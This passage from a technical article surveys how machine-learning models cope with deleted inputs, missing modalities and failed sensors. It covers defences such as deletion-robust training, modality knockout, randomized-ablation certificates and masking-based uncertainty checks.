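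Unfamiliarity with blank images is a simpler cause that could also contribute. The jointly trained model first saw one in the test, while its text-only twin saw one throughout training. This is the missingness bias that black squares cause in photographs, but with a whole input missing. Shuffling the A-OKVQA pictures so that each question came with the wrong one avoids blank images, and accuracy was still only 39.85%. But a wrong picture can mislead a model in ways that a blank can't, so the similar score doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as a cause.

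On all three datasets, the cross-attention model also did worse with its text removed than a model trained on images alone.

### Losing a camera or a laser scanner

Cars and robots often combine a camera with a laser scanner or a touch sensor, and any of these can fail while the machine is moving. A model trained on one sensor can then serve as a backup. In an invented example, a car's detector finds 90% of pedestrians with both sensors and 84% after the camera fails, while a detector trained on the scanner alone finds 88%. The car could avoid 4 of the 6 points of loss by switching to the scanner-only detector as soon as the camera fails, so a loss that looks acceptable may still be larger than necessary.

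This works only if the car detects the failure. Black frames from a dead camera are easy to detect, but a camera that keeps repeating its last frame sends an image that looks normal and is out of date. A test should therefore include frozen frames as well as black ones.

The effect of removing a sensor depends as much on the tasks in the test as on the sensor. A scanner measures distance and can locate a car ahead without the camera, but it can't read the colour of a traffic light. A benchmark that scores only the boxes drawn around vehicles could show a tiny drop when the camera is removed, but it wouldn't test whether the car will stop at a red light.

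For a robot arm, a small drop in success when the camera is covered may mean that the task never required sight. If the cup is always in the same place, an arm that has learned a fixed movement will pick it up without seeing it. Moving the cup a few centimetres shows whether the arm was using its camera. If it was, it will miss the cup only when the camera is covered, but if it was repeating a fixed movement, it will miss either way.

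## Training against deletion, guarantees and checks in use

A developer who knows which deletions break a model can train it to withstand them. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) treats training such a classifier as a game. The learner chooses the weights, and an adversary then deletes the K features from each example whose removal does the most damage. A feature is one element of the input, such as a pixel or the count of one word, and deleting it sets it to 0.

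The learner looks for the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊

where xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1. The small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as 0. The adversary supplies sᵢ, the sum of the K largest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, which are the contributions of the K features that do most to support the right answer. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how heavily errors count. Without sᵢ, this is the standard support vector machine.

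Because the adversary only has to sort the contributions, a standard solver can find the best weights exactly. But the game has more variables than the ordinary problem, roughly a million instead of 2,000 for 1,000 examples with 1,000 features each.

### How the game spreads the weight

Suppose the training data consist of one spam email, which contains "prize" three times and "winner" and "claim" once each, and one legitimate email, which contains none of these words. The classifier adds a constant, which the adversary can't delete, and answers "spam" if the total is above 0. If C is large enough to rule out any training loss, the best solutions are as follows.

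| | Count in the spam | Ordinary weight | Contribution | Weight with K = 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 3 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "winner" | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| "claim" | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | – | – | −1 | – | −1 |
| Total | | | 1 | | 2 |
| Total without "prize" | | | −0.64 | | 1 |

The ordinary classifier relies on "prize", so a spammer can get through by dropping that word. The game makes all three words contribute equally, so the total stays at 1 whichever word is deleted. But the new weights raise more false alarms. A legitimate email that mentions "winner" twice scores −0.64 under the ordinary weights and +1 under the new ones.

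Spreading the weight works only if the features are redundant. If "prize" were the only suspicious word in the email, an adversary allowed one deletion could remove all the evidence, and no choice of weights would help.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training examples per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted from the test images. As more pixels were deleted, its error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary support vector machine's. On a public set of spam emails, it did better even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the ordinary method overfits with only 50 training emails. On emails from one author's mailbox, it did better until about 20 words were deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always giving the more common answer.

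The digit experiment deleted pixels at random, so it doesn't test the worst case the method was designed for. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images. A developer who doesn't know how much of the input will be missing would have to guess K, and a high value would lower accuracy on intact inputs in exchange for protection that may never be needed.

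### Retraining on 247 deletions

For a neural network, developers have to search for damaging deletions and train on the ones they find, because sorting doesn't identify the most damaging ones. Vishwamitra and colleagues tried this with MMBT, one of the meme classifiers they had attacked. They generated 247 damaging deletions, added them to the original training data and retrained the model from scratch. It then classified nearly 100% of those 247 examples correctly, but new deletions still fooled it.

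They give no failure rate for the new deletions, so their result shows only that the retrained model isn't immune, which a single new failure is enough to prove. It doesn't establish their conclusion that such attacks are hard to defend against with traditional adversarial training. The attack had succeeded on 83.33% of inputs before retraining. If that rate had fallen to 40%, the model would still be "vulnerable", but the training would have helped a great deal.

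The defence was also weak. Adversarial training normally generates new attacks as the model changes, but this model was trained on one fixed batch made against its predecessor. It could reach nearly 100% by memorising the batch. Even a constant supply of new deletions may not prevent memorisation. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) trained a network on copies of the small CIFAR-10 photographs that kept only 75 random pixels, chosen anew each time. The network classified 99.33% of the training photographs correctly but only 74.08% of new ones.

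Deletion can also make training labels wrong. If a deletion removes the one hateful word from a meme and the training example keeps the label "hateful", the model learns to classify a harmless meme as hateful. Anyone who retrains on deletions should first discard or relabel examples that have lost the evidence for their labels.

### Knocking out whole modalities

Modality knockout trains a model to handle missing inputs, which it may never see if every modality is always present in training. At each training step, each modality has some chance of being replaced with a fixed placeholder, and the model has to answer from the others.

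Most versions keep the knockout rate fixed throughout training. Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, instead adjust it to how much the model relies on each modality:

1. Start with the same rate r for each of the d modalities, chosen so that (1 − r)ᵈ = 0.5. About half of the training examples then stay intact. For three modalities, r is 0.206.
2. Every few rounds of training, measure the model's performance on validation data with every possible combination of modalities.
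3. Calculate each modality's Shapley value φ from these results.
4. Subtract the smallest φ from all of them and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives each modality a weight.
5. Divide each weight by 1/d, raise the result to a power δ, and multiply by r. Keep the new rate between a minimum and a maximum.

The modalities that contribute most therefore disappear most often, which forces the model to learn from the others.

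One of the three medical tests was detecting prostate cancer from three kinds of MRI image (T2w, ADC and DWI). The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random cancer case above a random case without cancer. Guessing gives 0.5. The ± figures are standard deviations over five splits of the data.

| Images available | No knockout | Fixed knockout | ShapKO |
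|---|---|---|---|
| T2w | 0.656 | 0.685 ± 0.048 | 0.663 ± 0.067 |
| ADC | 0.732 | 0.738 ± 0.095 | 0.739 ± 0.143 |
| DWI | 0.773 | 0.818 ± 0.055 | 0.842 ± 0.055 |
| T2w and ADC | 0.747 | 0.765 ± 0.070 | 0.775 ± 0.113 |
| T2w and DWI | 0.777 | 0.824 ± 0.045 | 0.855 ± 0.036 |
| ADC and DWI | 0.831 | 0.839 ± 0.040 | 0.878 ± 0.038 |
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 ± 0.038 | 0.887 ± 0.029 |

The first column can illustrate the update. If a model with no images scores 0.5, the Shapley values are 0.055 for T2w, 0.120 for ADC and 0.156 for DWI. With δ at 0.5 and limits of 0.02 and 0.30, the knockout rates become 2%, 22% and 28%. T2w falls to the minimum because step 4 always gives the weakest modality a weight of 0, even if it is only slightly weaker than the next.

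ShapKO beat fixed knockout in six of the seven rows, but the evidence is weak. If the five splits were independent, only the gap in the last row would exceed twice its standard error. No inputs are missing in that row, so ShapKO's clearest gain isn't a gain in robustness. When DWI is missing, the score falls by 0.112 with ShapKO, 0.075 with fixed knockout and 0.084 with no knockout. ShapKO still scores slightly higher than fixed knockout after that loss, which matters more to a patient than the size of the drop.

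On the other tests, Nizam and colleagues report modest gains in predicting survival and clearer gains on six tasks that used hospital records, chest X-rays and clinical notes, especially when only one of the three was available. The method has to evaluate every combination of modalities, which is easy for three (7 combinations) but not for ten (1,023). It also optimises the average over combinations, so it gives no special protection against the worst one.

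### A vote that deletions can't overturn

Training against deletion makes failures rarer but doesn't prove that none remain. Unlike a search that finds no failures, a certificate proves that no deletion up to a certain size will change the model's answer on a particular input.

Levine and Feizi obtained certificates by random ablation. Their method makes many copies of an input, keeps only k randomly chosen elements in each, classifies every copy with a model trained on such reduced inputs, and returns the most common answer. A small deletion can't change many of the individual answers, because most copies didn't contain the deleted elements.

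Suppose the input has n elements and someone alters r of them. A copy that keeps k elements misses all r with probability C(n−r, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Such a copy is identical before and after the change, so its vote is too. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k).

No answer's share of the vote can therefore rise or fall by more than Δ. A winner with share p still wins if p − Δ is above one half.

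This guarantee covers any alteration, so it holds whatever colour fills in a deleted pixel. It is stronger when elements are removed entirely, as with points in a scan, because copies that would have contained a deleted point no longer exist and so can't vote for the wrong answer. The winner's new share of the vote is at least (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ), which stays above one half as long as p is above (1 + Δ)/2.

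With ten elements and two kept per copy, there are 45 possible copies. Suppose 36 of them produce a vote for "car" and 9 produce a vote for "sofa". In the worst case, every copy an attacker can affect originally produced a vote for "car".

| Elements affected | Copies that contain one | "Car" votes left | Share if the elements are altered | Share if they are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 27/45 = 60% | 27/36 = 75% |
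| 2 | 17 | 19 | 19/45 = 42% | 19/28 = 68% |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 12/45 = 27% | 12/21 = 57% |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 6/45 = 13% | 6/15 = 40% |

The vote guarantees "car" against one altered element or three removed ones, without any knowledge of how the classifier works.

### What the guarantees cost

Real inputs have far too many possible copies to count, so Levine and Feizi sampled 1,000 to find the winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share. The guarantee for each image therefore holds with 95% confidence. The table gives the median certified size, meaning that at least half of the test images are certified against any change to that many pixels. (Misclassified images count as uncertified.)

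| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of an ordinary network (%) | Median certified size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 45 of 784 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3 | 93.0 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0 | 76.2 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 11 |

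Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but also makes each copy more likely to include a pixel an attacker has altered. On MNIST with 45 pixels kept, altering 8 pixels can affect 38% of the copies, so the winner needs about 88% of the vote to guarantee the result. Altering 12 can affect more than half the copies, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee it.

The certified sizes are far smaller than the deletions in most tests. A single PatchDrop patch has 256 pixels, so the median ImageNet guarantee covers a sixteenth of one patch, and obtaining it lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi also attacked the certified model and needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat it. The smallest damaging change for a typical digit is therefore between 8 pixels, the lower bound from the certificate, and 31 pixels, the upper bound from the attack.

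Random ablation also reduces the fill-in problem, because the classifier trains on inputs with gaps. Levine and Feizi gave each grey pixel two values, its brightness s and 1 − s, and encoded a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real shade produces. Replacing missing pixels with the average grey instead lowered the certified size on MNIST from 8 to 7 and accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

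*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) extended the vote to point clouds in which an attacker modifies, adds or deletes points. It proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the classifier. On ModelNet40, with 16 points per copy, the vote was certifiably correct for 69.7% of objects when an attacker could modify any 30 points, whereas attacks reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 0%. The same votes guarantee at least 69.7% against the deletion of 30 points, because deleted points can't contribute votes for a wrong answer.

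In a scan of 1,024 points, for example, 30 points can affect 38% of the copies. The winner then needs about 88% of the vote to survive modification of those points, but only 69% to survive their deletion. *PointCert* (2023) offered deterministic guarantees, without the small risk of error that comes with sampled votes. It also adapts deletion attacks to models that classify by vote, by looking for critical points in each of many thinned copies.

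Short inputs are much harder to certify. If each copy of a ten-word question keeps four words, deleting one word affects 40% of the copies and deleting two affects 67%. The vote would have to exceed 70% to certify against one deletion and 83% to certify against two, with the model answering from only four words each time.

### Masking the image to check an answer

Deletion can also serve as a check while a model is in use, when the correct answer is unknown. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, by measuring whether the model's confidence depends on the image.

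1. The model answers the question as usual. The system records the entropy H of its word probabilities, which is low when the model is confident.
2. The system adds up the attention that the answer's words pay to each image patch in the middle layers, and masks the patches with the most.
3. It measures the entropy of the same answer with those patches masked.
4. The risk score is H − α(H_masked − H), where α is a number chosen in advance. A high score suggests a wrong answer.

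Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.3. Masking raises the first to 1.1 and the second to 0.35. With α at 1, the scores are −0.5 and 0.25, so the system rates the second answer, which hardly depended on the picture, as less reliable.

Park and colleagues tested the score on ViLP, which pairs ordinary pictures with pictures that contradict common knowledge. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one, which would be 50 with random guessing.

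| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradictory | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 44.5 |
| Rise after masking alone | 60.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| Both | 83.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

The models' confidence was useless as a warning on the contradictory pictures, but masking recovered much of the missing signal. The combined score did best in 14 of 16 comparisons across four models and four benchmarks, though some of its leads were only 0.1 points. With LLaVA, it took 0.73 seconds per question, while semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, took 7.05.

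The choice of region has a fairly small effect. On a benchmark with marked evidence, the combined score for LLaVA reached 78.6% when the mask covered that evidence, 77.8% when the region was chosen by attention and 73.3% when it was chosen at random. Attention is generally an unreliable guide to influence, but here it worked almost as well as the marked evidence. A score of 60% or 70% is too low to accept or reject answers automatically, and Park and colleagues recommend using the score alongside human oversight.

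### Masking as an alarm for attacks

The same deletion can reveal tampered inputs. In *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Raj, Jha and Jha assume that an attack makes a decision depend on a few pixels. They rank the pixels with integrated gradients, a method based on how the model's output changes between a blank image and the real one, and mask the top few. If the label changes, they treat the input as suspicious.

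Masking the top 0.4% of pixels in ImageNet pictures changed the label for 98% to nearly 100% of pictures with an adversarial patch, a printable sticker designed to force a wrong answer. It changed the label for 71% to 97% of pictures with small perturbations spread over the whole image. But it also changed the label for 33% of pictures that had not been attacked, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models are robust on benign inputs.

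That false-alarm rate would make the check impractical. If 100 of 10,000 pictures carry a patch, the check catches about 99 of them but also flags about 3,270 unpatched ones, so about 97% of its alarms are false. Masking only 0.1% lowers the false-alarm rate to 18%. Some false alarms are unavoidable because some unpatched pictures have all their evidence in a very small area. Raj and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the attribution scores as well as the label.

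### Deleting the attacker's points

A system can go further and always delete the most influential elements before it classifies an input, in the hope that they are the attacker's. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), a different team from PointGuard's, tested this defence in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* by removing the 200 points with the largest gradients from scans of 1,024 points. The table shows the percentage of attacks on PointNet that succeeded.

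| Attack | No defence | 200 random points removed | 200 salient points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Small shifts, limited by l₂ distance | 99.1 | 98.4 | 51.8 |
| Small shifts, limited by distance to the original points | 100 | 98.7 | 55.5 |
| Small shifts along the surface | 89.8 | 86.3 | 41.6 |
| Surface reshaped and points spread evenly over it | 97.5 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Thin sticks added to the object | 93.8 | 93.2 | 89.5 |
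| Regions pulled towards chosen positions | 99.9 | 95.3 | 88.5 |

The defence roughly halves the success of the first three attacks, partly because of max pooling. Points outside the critical set have no gradient, so a gradient attack does not move them, and the model can still identify the object from them after the salient points are deleted. The last three attacks remain effective because they change the object's shape through many connected points, so deleting some of them leaves the false feature in place.

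An attacker who expects the defence can also prepare for it. When Liu and colleagues dropped 524 random points at every step while computing the l₂ attack, its success rate against the defended PointNet rose from 51.8% to 78.8%. But the same change made the attack weaker on DGCNN.

The first row of the last column shows that, on clean scans, the defence made PointNet misclassify 7.7% of the objects it had previously classified correctly. This is surprisingly low, since Zheng and colleagues cut PointNet's accuracy to 44.3% by deleting the same number of points. The defence computes simple gradient scores once, whereas their attack used the correct class and recalculated its scores between deletions. A better ranking would make the defence delete more of the real evidence. Removing more points has the same effect, and PointNet misclassified over 20% of clean objects when nearly half the points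 were removed.

### Robust answers without evidence

Training against deletion and certifying against it both reward a model for keeping its answer after a deletion, even when the answer should change. A certificate against the loss of any one word would guarantee the same label for "The room was not clean" and "The room was clean", so the model would have to mislabel one of them. Training causes a similar problem if pictures keep the label "red" after the umbrella is deleted. The model can then lower its loss only by guessing the colour from the beach, which makes it insensitive to missing evidence.

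The remedy is to reward the model for low confidence whenever a deletion has removed the evidence, much as Feng and colleagues did with shortened questions. This requires evidence labels or a label check for the training data, so it takes much more work than deleting elements at random.

Hardening a model could also weaken the run-time check. VAUQ works because masking important patches makes a well-grounded answer less certain. A model that has learned to stay confident when those patches are missing would show a smaller rise in entropy, so its grounded answers would be harder to tell from its guesses. These experiments don't test that prediction, but running VAUQ on the same model before and after knockout training would be a simple way to do so.
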